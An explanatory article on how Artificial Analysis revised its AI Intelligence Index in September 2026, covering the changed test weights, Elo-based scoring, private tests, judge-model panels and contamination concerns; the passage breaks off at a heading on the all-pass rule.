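# How Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index in September 2026 (versions 4.2 and 4.3)

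## What the Intelligence Index is and what happened in September 2026

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (the Index) is a score from 0 to 100 that sums up how well an AI language model does on about ten tests. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking company that publishes it, released two revisions in September 2026, version 4.2 on 4 September and version 4.3 on 7 September. Both came out shortly after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. Astra ranked fifth before the revisions. It moved up to second in version 4.2, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and the two models tied for first in version 4.3 with 53 points each.

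Artificial Analysis changed the tests, their weights and parts of the grading, while the models stayed the same. These changes lowered Fable 5.1's score from 66 points on 1 September to 53 six days later, although the model hadn't become any worse. Scores from different versions therefore can't be compared, but the models' rankings can, and it was the rankings that people argued about.

### The company and its customers

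Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron began Artificial Analysis in 2023. Hill-Smith was building a legal AI assistant at the time and had trouble choosing a model for it, according to *Artificial Analysis*, a profile on the site of the conference organiser AI Engineer. They launched the project publicly in 2024. By its own count, Artificial Analysis has since benchmarked more than 500 models. It also measures the cloud services that host models and the chips they run on.

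The Index is meant for people who, like Hill-Smith before them, need to compare many models but can't test them all. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis says that the score has limits and may not suit every use, but that it knows of no more useful metric for comparing language models. The tests are in English and mostly use text, though a few include images. The company measures speech and other languages separately.

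Many people rely on the Index nonetheless. Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the organisations that cite its work, along with the Financial Times, Bloomberg and the US Federal Reserve. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog, used the Index in August 2026 to show how good small models had become. Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 52, one point behind a model with 753 billion. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary from an Italian firm, OpenAI included the Index in its launch tables for Astra, although Astra came only fourth there. Journalists also use the Index to check the labs' claims. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article in the French trade press dated 4 September, compared OpenAI's claims with results from Artificial Analysis and a second evaluator, Vals AI, and reported that neither evaluator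 had found a major advance.

Artificial Analysis calls itself independent, and the backers it names are individuals, not AI labs. But it does business with the industry it ranks. It sells advice and custom benchmarks to organisations that adopt AI and, as AI Engineer notes, to technology providers. Artificial Analysis (2026) stated in its Fable 5.1 article that it had supported Anthropic with pre-release evaluation. Astra's score appeared on launch day, when OpenAI was still limiting the model to selected organisations, so Artificial Analysis presumably had early access to it too. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to launch a benchmark from that lab.

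One of the backers is Andrew Ng, the machine-learning researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI. His investment is relevant to one of the friendlier accounts of the Index, *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, which DeepLearning.AI published and which discloses the investment. None of these ties is evidence that a lab bought its score. Artificial Analysis has ties to several rival labs, which makes favouritism toward any one of them seem a little less likely but gives the company reasons to stay on good terms with all of them.

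### The terms, with examples

Each test in the Index is called a component test. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. A component test's weight is the percentage of the Index that it contributes. A model that scores 20 points higher on a test gains two points on the Index if the test's weight is 10%, but only one point if it is 5%. Changing the weights can therefore reorder two models with different strengths even if their answers stay the same.

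A test is saturated when the leading models all score so high that it no longer separates them. AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, was saturated by the time Artificial Analysis dropped it in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 96.68%. Scores this high may reflect real skill, or the models may have been trained on the questions, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

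A partial remedy is a private test, whose questions or answers are withheld from the public so that labs can't train on them. AutomationBench-AA tests models on office workflows across simulated business software. Zapier, the software company that developed it, keeps its 657 tasks out of the public dataset. CritPt is a collection of research-level physics problems. Only its solutions are secret, and its creators grade answers on their own server.

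Software can check multiple-choice answers, but Artificial Analysis uses a language model, called a judge model, to grade free-form answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions from many academic fields, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna checks whether an answer means the same as the reference answer. Where grading takes more judgement, the company uses a panel of models from three labs to limit any bias a judge may have toward models from its own lab.

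A business report or a spreadsheet has no reference answer, so a judge compares two models' work on the same task and picks the better one. A formula borrowed from chess turns many of these verdicts into Elo ratings. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 to every rating would change nothing. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional tasks, Fable 5.1 had a rating of 1,853 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5 had 1,824. Under the standard Elo formula, that 29-point gap means Fable's work would win only about 54% of the time, and the two ratings' confidence intervals overlapped. Because the scale has no natural zero, it needs an anchor, which is a reference model or human level fixed at a chosen rating. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis set human experts at 1,000 on GDPval-AA v2.

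Many of the newer component tests consist of agentic tasks, which a model completes over many steps using tools, such as running code or calling other software. To do this, the model needs a harness, the software that provides its tools and turns and sets its limits. Artificial Analysis has its own harness, called Stirrup. On AA-Briefcase, a test built around simulated business projects, Stirrup gives the model an isolated computer with no internet connection and up to 500 turns per task. The choice of harness is part of the test because the same model can score differently with a different one.

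Two more settings, effort and fallback, belong to the model itself. The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers, and "max" is the highest. Fable 5.1 scored 58 on the Index at low effort and 66 at max, where it generated eleven times as much text. That eight-point difference is larger than the gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra ever was, so a comparison that leaves out the effort setting is of little use. Fallback concerns Fable 5.1 in particular. When a safety filter flags a request, Anthropic's servers pass it to another Claude model (Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 in the September tests), and that model's answer counts toward Fable's score. In the 1 September evaluation, fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens (the word fragments that models generate).

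### The Index before September

The Index dates from January 2024 and had been revised in quick succession before, when version 2.2 replaced version 2.1 after a single day in August 2025. Version 4.0 began the current series in January 2026. It replaced three largely saturated tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding with GDPval-AA, CritPt and the factual-knowledge test AA-Omniscience, and GPT-5.2 led with a score of 51. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1, which gave more weight to agentic tasks, upgraded three tests and removed IFBench because it was saturated. Version 4.1.1, released on 6 August, fixed existing tests by introducing a newer judge model for three and a corrected edition of a fourth. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, and Claude Opus 5 stayed in first place with 63.

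Version 4.1.1 was current when Astra came out, and Artificial Analysis listed nine component tests in it. In September, Artificial Analysis replaced two of them and removed a third without a direct successor. Version 4.2 kept eight of the nine and changed the weight of each.

| Test | What the model has to do | What happened in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce documents, spreadsheets and other files for tasks from 44 occupations | Stayed, with a new anchor for its Elo scale (v4.2) |
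| τ³-Banking | Handle customer-support cases for a financial company with some 700 policy documents | Gave way to AutomationBench-AA (v4.3) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete 89 tasks through a computer's command line | Gave way to Terminal-Bench 4.0 (v4.3) |
| SciCode | Write Python code for scientific problems | Stayed, with more time for slow programs to finish (v4.2) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer 2,158 expert-level questions from many academic fields | Stayed |
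| GPQA Diamond | Answer 198 multiple-choice science questions | Left the Index (v4.2) |
| CritPt | Solve 70 research-level physics problems | Stayed |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer 6,000 factual questions, or admit to not knowing | Stayed |
| AA-LCR | Answer 100 questions, each on about 100,000 tokens of documents | Stayed, with corrections to its answer key (v4.2) |

### Nine days in September

- 1 September: Artificial Analysis publishes its result for Claude Fable 5.1. At 66 it is the highest score the company has measured, ahead of Claude Opus 5 (63) and Claude Fable 5 (62).
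- 3 September: OpenAI launches Astra. The announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, presents it as the world's most intelligent model and promises general access within days. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, notes that it costs the same per token as Fable 5.1 and takes it for OpenAI's direct competitor to that model. Artificial Analysis publishes its own result the same day, in the article that later became Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). At this point there is no tie. Astra has 61 points, five fewer than Fable 5.1 and no more than its own predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.6 is at 61 too, so a table of rounded scores shows Astra as joint fourth rather than fifth.
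- 4 September: Artificial Analysis (2026) announces version 4.2, which adds AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, and drops GPQA Diamond. Fable 5.1 leads and Astra is second, now four points above GPT-5.6 Sol. The company describes the release as an early instalment of version 5.
- 7 September: Version 4.3 replaces two more tests, and Astra and Fable 5.1 tie at 53.
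- 9 September: Artificial Analysis rewrites its Astra article to match version 4.3, at the same web address.

The rewrite is easy to miss because a link from 3 September now leads to the new version, dated 9 September. OODA Loop's news brief *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduced the original opening, according to which Astra used fewer tokens on the Index than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, but its higher prices outweighed the saving. In the new opening, Astra equals Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost.

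Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 on 27 October, raising the share of the Index based on private tests to 60%. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by Astra with 57. By 17 November, newer models ranked above both. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

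## How the score is computed and how the weights changed

The Index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis puts each component test's result on a scale from 0 to 100, multiplies it by the test's weight and adds up the products:

Index = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₙ × sₙ

Here s is a model's score on a test and w is the test's weight. The weights add up to 100%. AA-Omniscience appears in the sum twice, once for accuracy and once for how rarely a model makes up an answer. The sum therefore had ten terms in version 4.1.1, which used nine tests, and eleven in versions 4.2 and 4.3, which used ten tests.

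Changing a test's weight changes how many Index points the same answers are worth. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had answered 67.2% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, the highest accuracy the company had measured. Accuracy on this test had a weight of 8% that day, so the result was worth 5.4 points. Three days later the weight was 10%, and the same result was worth 6.7 points.

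The weights have a fixed total, so raising one test's weight means lowering another's. If Artificial Analysis moves ten percentage points of weight from a test on which a model scores 80 to one on which it scores 30, the model's Index score falls by five points. Such shifts helped lower the Index scores of all the leading models in September.

Most component scores are simple percentages. When a model attempts the same question several times, Artificial Analysis averages over the attempts, so a problem that the model solves three times out of five counts as 0.6. A test's weight does not depend on its number of questions. CritPt had 70 problems and Humanity's Last Exam had 2,158 questions, but each of the two made up 10% of the Index from version 4.2 on. One CritPt problem was therefore worth 0.14 Index points, about thirty times as much as one question from Humanity's Last Exam.

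Artificial Analysis also uses the Index weights to calculate the average cost per task, which people often quote alongside the score. It works out what a task costs on each test, then takes the weighted average. For version 4.3, the average was $3.26 for Astra and $7.63 for Fable 5.1. Costs, like scores, are not comparable across versions because the tasks and weights differ.

### From an Elo rating to a component score

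AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA v2 produce Elo ratings, which have no natural maximum, so Artificial Analysis needs a rule to fit them into the range from 0 to 100. For AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis gives this rule in its methodology:

component score = 100 × clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

"Clamp" means that a result below 0 counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1, so a rating of 500 or less gives no points and a rating of 2,500 or more gives 100. In between, every 20 Elo points are worth one point. GPT-5.5 at medium effort, the anchor of AA-Briefcase, has a rating of 1,000, so its component score is 100 × (1,000 − 500) / 2,000 = 25. At a weight of 15%, that adds 3.75 points to its Index score. The methodology states this rule for version 1.1 of AA-Briefcase, which came after version 4.3 of the Index. But version 1.1 changed only how the company fits the ratings,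 so the conversion should have been the same in early September.

GDPval-AA v2 very probably used the same rule in September. *GDPval-AA v2*, a July 2026 wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, gives that rule for the test, and in August the company's home page labelled the test's scores "(Elo-500)/2000". The version history lists no change to the rule in version 4.2 or 4.3. Version 4.2 introduced a new anchor, but that can't reorder the models by itself. If the new anchor raises every rating by 100 points, every model gains five points on the component and, at a weight of 10%, half a point on the Index. Only a model outside the range from 500 to 2,500 would gain less.

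The tasks in GDPval-AA v2 come from OpenAI, which published the GDPval dataset in September 2025 to measure how well models do paid professional work. Artificial Analysis uses the 220 public tasks, five for each of 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote them, based on their own work. The model being tested can run code and search the web for up to 250 turns. One judge model from a panel of three makes each comparison and isn't told which models made the files.

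Human experts are rated 1,000 on this test, so expert-level work scores 25 points out of 100. Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1,818 in June and scored 65.9. To score 100, a model would have to beat the experts 99.98% of the time under the standard Elo formula. Every 400-point gain in Elo adds 20 points to the component, even though the effect on win rate varies. Rising from 1,000 to 1,400 increases a model's win rate against the experts from 50% to 91%, while rising from 1,400 to 1,800 increases it only to 99%. The test can therefore still separate models that have all overtaken the experts, but a large gap between two such models may be a poor guide to how often either would disappoint a client.

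The ratings also depend on how reliable the judges are. In OpenAI's own study, according to systems-analysis.ru, an automated grader agreed with human experts about 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another about 71% of the time. That grader wasn't the panel that Artificial Analysis uses, so the figures are only a rough guide. They do suggest that even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with the experts, who disagreed with one another on more than a quarter of the comparisons.

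A model's Elo rating can drift when new models join the comparison. To keep the Index steady, Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses for the Index when it adds a model, but the rating on the public leaderboard can still change. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who lists Index scores in his gallery of model designs, warns that averages computed from the published results can therefore differ from the official total. For example, Claude Fable 5's published rating on GDPval-AA v2 fell from 1,818 in June to about 1,756 in July. The benchmark's weight was 20% at the time, so recomputing the model's Index score with the July rating would have given a result 0.6 points too low.

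### The weights in three versions

Version 4.1.1 kept the weights of version 4.1. The table gives each weight as a percentage of the Index, grouped by Artificial Analysis's four categories.

| Category | Component test | v4.1 and v4.1.1 | v4.2 | v4.3 | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA v2 | 20 | 10 | 10 | No |
| Agents | τ³-Banking | 14 | 5 | – | No |
| Agents | AA-Briefcase | – | 15 | 15 | Yes |
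| Agents | AutomationBench-AA | – | – | 5 | Yes |
| Agents | Category total | 34 | 30 | 30 | |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16 | 10 | – | No |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | – | 10 | No |
| Coding | SciCode | 8 | 10 | 10 | No |
| Coding | Category total | 24 | 20 | 20 | |
| Scientific Reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | 12 | 10 | 10 | No |
| Scientific Reasoning | GPQA Diamond | 6 | – | – | No |
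| Scientific Reasoning | CritPt | 6 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Scientific Reasoning | Category total | 24 | 20 | 20 | |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 4 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| General | GDP.pdf | – | 10 | 10 | No |
| General | AA-LCR | 6 | 5 | 5 | No |
| General | Category total | 18 | 30 | 30 | |
| All | Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | |
| All | Private tests | 18 | 40 | 45 | |

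Version 4.2 reallocated 34 of the Index's 100 points of weight. GDPval-AA v2 lost ten points, τ³-Banking nine, Terminal-Bench six, Humanity's Last Exam two and AA-LCR one. Removing GPQA Diamond freed the other six. The two new tests, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, received 25 points between them. The remaining nine went to tests already in the Index, with the largest increase going to CritPt, whose weight rose from 6% to 10%.

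Much of this doesn't show in the category totals. Agents fell only from 34% to 30%, but half of the new total came from a newly added test. General gained the most, rising from 18% to 30%, and nearly all of the gain came from GDP.pdf.

The totals also depend on how Artificial Analysis sorts the tests. Terminal-Bench, for instance, consists of agentic tasks but counts as Coding. All agentic tests together made up 50% of the Index in version 4.1 and 40% in version 4.2. The drop is a little surprising, because the company had presented version 4.1 as a shift toward agentic work less than three months earlier. It announced version 4.2 as a move toward more realistic tasks, which can be true even though agentic tests lost weight. On GDP.pdf, a model reads long professional documents but answers in a single turn, without tools. If GDP.pdf counts as office work, the share of office and customer-service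 tasks grew from 34% to 40%, while the share of tasks that take many steps shrank.

Cutting the weight of GDPval-AA v2 from 20% to 10% had the largest effect of any change to an existing test. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the Index and GPT-5.5 scored 55. Their GDPval-AA v2 ratings were 1,818 and 1,531, a gap of 287 Elo points, or 14 points in the component score. At a 20% weight, the test accounted for 2.9 points of Fable 5's lead, and at 10% it would have accounted for 1.4.

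Humanity's Last Exam lost much less weight. It has 2,500 questions, of which Artificial Analysis uses only those without images. They cover mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities, so the test fits only loosely under Scientific Reasoning. The model has to give an explanation, an answer and its confidence in that answer, but only the answer affects its score. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, which assembled the test, chose the questions partly because several models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did badly on them. Artificial Analysis therefore advises against comparing those models directly with others on this test. The warning doesn't apply to Astra or its rivals in September 2026.

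Version 4.3 did not change the total weight of any category. It replaced two tests that together made up 15% of the index, and the new tests kept the same weights. Together, versions 4.2 and 4.3 changed what 49 of the index's 100 points measured.

All the weights in version 4.2 are multiples of five. Artificial Analysis gave reasons for the direction of the changes, such as realism and protection against gaming, but not for the exact figures. There is probably no right answer to whether research physics should make up 6% or 10% of a general score. The weights reflect a judgment about which abilities matter, and a buyer who needs a coding assistant would reasonably choose different weights.

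### Which tests count as private

In version 4.1, only AA-Omniscience (12%) and CritPt (6%) had secret questions or answers, so private tests made up 18% of the index. With AA-Briefcase and higher weights for those two tests, the private share rose to 40% in version 4.2. AutomationBench-AA raised it to 45% in version 4.3. When Artificial Analysis announced version 4.2, it described 40% as double the version 4.1 share, though by its own table of weights the share was 2.2 times as large.

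Artificial Analysis wrote the questions in AA-Omniscience itself. They cover fields such as business, law, health and software engineering. A judge model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The accuracy component is the share of correct answers. The other component is 100% minus what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Among the questions that the model did not get right, this rate is the share that it answered incorrectly when it could have declined.

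This scoring heavily penalizes guessing. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and declines to answer the rest. At the weights of version 4.2, it earns 6 points for accuracy and all 5 for not hallucinating, for a total of 11. If it instead guesses on the rest and gets a quarter of those guesses right, its accuracy rises to 70%, but it answers the remaining questions wrong. It then earns 7 points for accuracy and none for not hallucinating.

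Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). Artificial Analysis found the two models level on its separate AA-Omniscience Index, which runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The Intelligence Index instead scores accuracy and hallucination as two components, which together gave 8.4 points to Fable 5 and 8.1 to Fable 5.1 at the weights of version 4.2. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for Astra, which adds about two Index points at the new weight.

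AA-Omniscience was partly public in September. Artificial Analysis had published 600 of the 6,000 questions as a sample and didn't remove them from the test until October.

CritPt is less private, because only its solutions are secret. Physicists wrote the problems for the test and hadn't published them elsewhere. The model works through a problem and then, in a second step, puts its answer into a fixed format (a number, a formula or a short Python function). It gets five attempts at every problem.

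The private share would be smaller if only tests with secret questions counted, which would exclude CritPt. It would still rise substantially, from 12% in version 4.1 to 30% in version 4.2 and 35% in version 4.3.

### How much private tests help

Private tests are meant to prevent contamination, which happens when test questions or answers end up in a model's training data. This can happen by accident, when a lab collects web pages that quote a test, or on purpose. Either way, the model's score rises without a matching rise in ability. Artificial Analysis focuses on deliberate contamination and says private tests make it harder for labs to game the results. In its two September announcements, it gave no example of a lab doing this and no estimate of how much contamination had raised scores on its public tests.

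The company could have made such an estimate with AA-Omniscience. A model trained on the 600 public questions should have done better on them than on the other 5,400, provided the two groups were equally hard. A clear gap would have been good evidence of contamination, and the lack of one would have weakened the case for keeping questions secret.

CritPt offers some indirect evidence of real progress. When its authors released a corrected second version in the autumn of 2026, seven leading models solved 30 of the 70 problems in all five attempts. The models had code tools, which they lacked in the version that the Index used in September, so the results aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. But they are hard to attribute to memorised solutions, because the authors had never published any. Even private tests can become saturated, though, and Artificial Analysis dropped those 30 problems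 from the Index in October.

A model can also look up an answer during a test. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test that joined the Index in October, uses public software repositories, and an attempt scores zero if a scanner finds that the model looked up the solution. A model could also look up answers on GDPval-AA v2, because the tasks are public and web search is allowed. AA-Briefcase runs without an internet connection.

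Artificial Analysis can't easily keep its questions secret from the developer of a closed model, because testing the model means sending them to servers that the developer runs or rents. A developer that kept this traffic would have the questions, though not the answers. This makes no difference for CritPt, whose problems are already public. It could matter more for AA-Briefcase, because the tasks have no single right answer and practising on them might be enough to raise a model's rating. Nothing suggests that any lab has done this.

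The more serious objection is that outsiders can't check whether a private test's questions are sensible, whether its reference answers are right or whether it suits one lab's models. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis corrected the answer key for 16 of the 100 questions in AA-LCR, a public test that it wrote itself. It also found ambiguous or faulty questions in AA-Omniscience when it revised that test in October, and CritPt had errors that needed correcting too. Anyone could have found the mistakes in AA-LCR, but outsiders have to rely on the owners of private tests to look for mistakes and admit them.

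Artificial Analysis wrote AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience and runs their grading. Its own private tests made up 12% of the Index in version 4.1 and 30% in versions 4.2 and 4.3. The other private tests are AutomationBench-AA, whose tasks Zapier holds, and CritPt, where the physicists behind the problems grade the answers. Researchers must still apply through Artificial Analysis to use the CritPt server, and it grants access case by case.

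The company publishes material about its private tests, including sample tasks, its prompts, the names of the judge models and the code of Stirrup. Outsiders can use this material to judge whether the method is sound, but not to confirm a particular score. With a private test, readers have to trust the tester instead of the labs. That seems reasonable because the labs have so much to gain from a high rank, though it would be better if an outside auditor had access to the questions.

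Readers who don't want to make that trade can apply the formula themselves, because Artificial Analysis publishes each model's result on each test. In version 4.3, the tests that it doesn't count as private had 55% of the weight. Dividing each of their weights by 0.55 gives an index of public tests only, in which GDPval-AA v2 and Humanity's Last Exam, for example, count for 18% each. This index is easier to check, but labs could have trained on every test in it.

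## The tests added and removed in version 4.2

Version 4.2 added two tests, AA-Briefcase (15% of the Index) and GDP.pdf (10%), and dropped GPQA Diamond, which had made up 6%. GPQA Diamond is a science exam, and by 2026 the leading models got nearly every question right. The new tests imitate office tasks, and even the best models' work has at least one fault on most of them.

### AA-Briefcase

AA-Briefcase is a test of long office projects that Artificial Analysis launched in June 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), experts from companies such as Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group spent months developing its 91 tasks. The tasks belong to four scenarios, set in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy-industry strategy. Each scenario simulates a business project that lasts several weeks and has its own emails, chat messages,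 meeting transcripts, spreadsheets and company documents. The scenarios have nearly 2,000 source files in total, including exports that contain more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages. Some of the files contradict each other, as they would in a real company.

The weeks are only partly connected, because a model completes each task in a separate run and never sees its earlier submissions. Where a task builds on an earlier one, Artificial Analysis can supply a standard version of the earlier work, so a mistake in week one doesn't ruin week four. That makes the results easier to compare, but it doesn't test how a model deals with the effects of its own mistakes, which is a hard part of long projects.

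The model works on an isolated computer, where it can run code and, if it accepts images, view the pages and charts it has made. It can't ask anyone for clarification. It hands in its files under the exact names the task specifies, along with a short summary. It can also abandon a task as impossible. In June, models used far fewer than the 500 turns allowed. Gemini 3.5 Flash had one of the highest averages, at about 88. Claude Fable 5 still cost more than $31 per task, or over $2,800 for one pass through the test.

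Judge models then grade the files in three ways. They use a rubric, a list of yes-or-no checks, to assess whether the model followed the instructions, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. To grade analytical quality, a judge compares two models' work on the same task and picks the more thorough and better-supported one, or calls a tie. In a separate comparison of the same kind, a judge picks the work that looks more professional.

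### An example task

The 91 tasks are secret, but Artificial Analysis published a fifth scenario as a sample that doesn't count toward the results. The copy on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, *AA Briefcase Lite*, includes the checks. In this scenario, a firm called Halberd is considering investing in Aurora Eggs, a New Zealand egg producer. The first task is to draw a one-page overview of the country's egg market. The model has to submit the page as a PDF, along with its source code in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

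There are eleven yes-or-no checks, one of which concerns Aurora's market share. The share is 15% in a draft in the chat, but an industry expert puts it at 18% in a later interview. To pass this check, the model has to use a figure between 17% and 19%, rank Aurora second in the country and show that it is a private company.

Another check covers the date by which shops will stop selling eggs from caged hens. The two big supermarket groups promised this date, but no law requires it, so a model that presents it as a legal ban fails. House rules also require the page to use US spelling and not to recommend for or against the investment. Most checks combine several such conditions, and missing one fails the whole check.

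The judge also compares pages on analysis and presentation. For analysis, it considers how many sources a page draws on and whether the reader can tell where the numbers come from. For presentation, it assesses matters such as spacing, and a page with overlapping shapes almost always loses.

The sample looks realistic, if a little fussy, and a competent human analyst could easily miss some of these points. Claude Fable 5 had the best rubric results in June, but it passed every check on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. No model scored above 50% on 31 of the 91 tasks. A large part of the problem was that models missed information. The strongest group of models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the prompt, but about 40% of those that needed five or more source files.

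### From three grades to one rating

Artificial Analysis combines the three grades into one Elo rating. The comparisons of analysis and presentation already produce winners and losers. For the rubric, the company creates artificial matches in which the model with the better result on a task wins. It then finds the ratings that best fit all the results together.

The rating therefore measures how a model compares with other models, not how much of the work it got right. If Artificial Analysis had used the share of fully solved tasks instead, Fable 5's component score would have been 3 out of 100 in June. The rating is also anchored to a model (GPT-5.5 at medium effort), so a buyer can't tell from it how a model's work compares with a consultant's.

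AA-Briefcase has since moved to version 1.1, whose ratings aren't comparable with those of September. On the December leaderboard, for instance, Fable 5.1 has a rating of 1,669, but that isn't the figure that entered version 4.2 of the Index. Artificial Analysis now fits the ratings with a method called Crowd-BT, which allows for judges who pick the wrong winner. In its standard form, the method works like this:

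P(judge prefers A) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that model A's work is better than its opponent's, and η is the probability that the judge picks the better work. If both are 90%, the judge picks model A in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of comparisons. A method that assumes the judge is always right converts this 82% into a lead of 263 Elo points. Crowd-BT corrects for the judge's errors and gives a lead of 382 points, which corresponds to the true 90%. The correction hardly changes the order of the models, but it can widen the gaps between them. The artificial matches for the rubric don't need it, because no judge decides them.

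When version 4.2 came out, Artificial Analysis reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 led AA-Briefcase, the larger of the two new tests. GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came next. Astra scored about 85 Elo points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the standard Elo formula, a lead of that size means Astra would beat Sol about 62% of the time.

### The judges of AA-Briefcase

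The judges come from three labs whose models the Index ranks. In November the methodology listed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for the rubric, and Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash for the comparisons. Version 1.1 changed only the fitting, so the same models were probably judging in September. Opus 5 and Sol were near the top of the ranking that month.

Artificial Analysis draws one of the three judges on a panel for each verdict, rather than having all three vote, and balances the draws so that each judge gets a similar share. The same judge grades every model on a given rubric check.

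If judges favour models from their own lab, this arrangement cancels much of the effect, at least between the three labs on the panel. Suppose every judge picks its own lab's model ten percentage points too often. When Fable 5.1 is compared with Astra, the Claude judge helps one and the GPT judge helps the other by the same amount. Meta has no judge on the panel, so its Muse Spark would lose a third of those ten points against Fable 5.1, because the Claude judge decides a third of the comparisons. For two evenly matched models, that is about 23 Elo points, or less than 0.2 Index points even if the whole rating moved that far. Labs outside the panel could therefore have a small handicap, but probably not a decisive one. In June, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese lab Z.AI came third, ahead of GPT-5.5, without a judge from its own lab.

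The ranking could be skewed if one lab's judge were more biased than the others. By December, ten of the top fifteen entries in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* were Anthropic's, counting different effort settings separately, and none were OpenAI's. The most likely explanation is that Claude models are good at this sort of work. In the June tests, Fable 5 looked at images of its own output and other files 21 times per task on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hardly ever did. The models that looked most often also had the best presentation ratings. But a Claude judge with a strong preference for Claude's style would also move Claude models up the ranking. Artificial Analysis could settle this without revealing any tasks by publishing separate ratings based on each judge's verdicts alone.

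The judges also don't see the source files when they grade against the rubric. They receive the task, the check and the files the model submitted, so they can see that a report cites an email, but not whether the email contains what the report claims. The checks include many of the correct figures, such as Aurora's market share, so judges can catch some invented facts. They could still miss a made-up source for a claim that no check covers.

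AA-Briefcase has a small sample for its weight in the Index. It has 91 tasks from four projects, and each model attempts them once. AA-Omniscience, the only other test that counts for as much, had 6,000 questions in September. A model that happens to handle the files of one AA-Briefcase project badly could score lower on a quarter of the test.

### GDP.pdf

GDP.pdf comes from Surge AI, a company that sells expert-written training data to AI labs. It is designed to test models on the questions people actually ask about documents at work (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026). Surge AI recruited physicians, attorneys, bankers, insurance adjusters and other professionals to write the tasks from their own experience. The test has 100 tasks, ten for each of ten fields. The company kept a question only if at least two leading models had made a serious mistake on it, such as a wrong answer or an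 invented claim. It rejected any question a model could answer from general knowledge.

The answer often depends on a detail that is easy to overlook. In one task, the model has to list the first five companies that offered paid bereavement leave. Sorting the table by date puts Mastercard in the top five, but a footnote changes its date and removes it from the list. Another task concerns an insurance claim after a collision with a motor home in which somebody lives full time. The policy appears to cover the accident, but its exclusions rule out vehicles used as a residence. According to Garre and colleagues, models read the main clause correctly and stopped there. Some questions have no answer in the document, and the model has to recognise that.

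The documents total 4,592 pages, or about 46 per task. Garre and colleagues found that length predicted difficulty poorly. Some of the hardest questions were a single line about one table or chart. Each model attempts every task five times, for a total of 500 attempts.

Artificial Analysis uses software to extract the text of every page and gives all of it to the model. Models that accept images also get pictures of the pages, though the company later changed how it handles these. Surge passes the original PDF to each lab's document reader, so its scores depend partly on how good that reader is. Artificial Analysis's method compares the models themselves more fairly, but somebody who uploads a PDF to a chatbot may get a result closer to Surge's.

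A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna in the November methodology, then checks the answer against one criterion at a time. It isn't given the document or the name of the model that wrote the answer. There are 1,275 criteria, about 13 per task. The Index uses the all-pass rate, the share of attempts that meet every criterion for the task.

### Why the all-pass rule gives low scores

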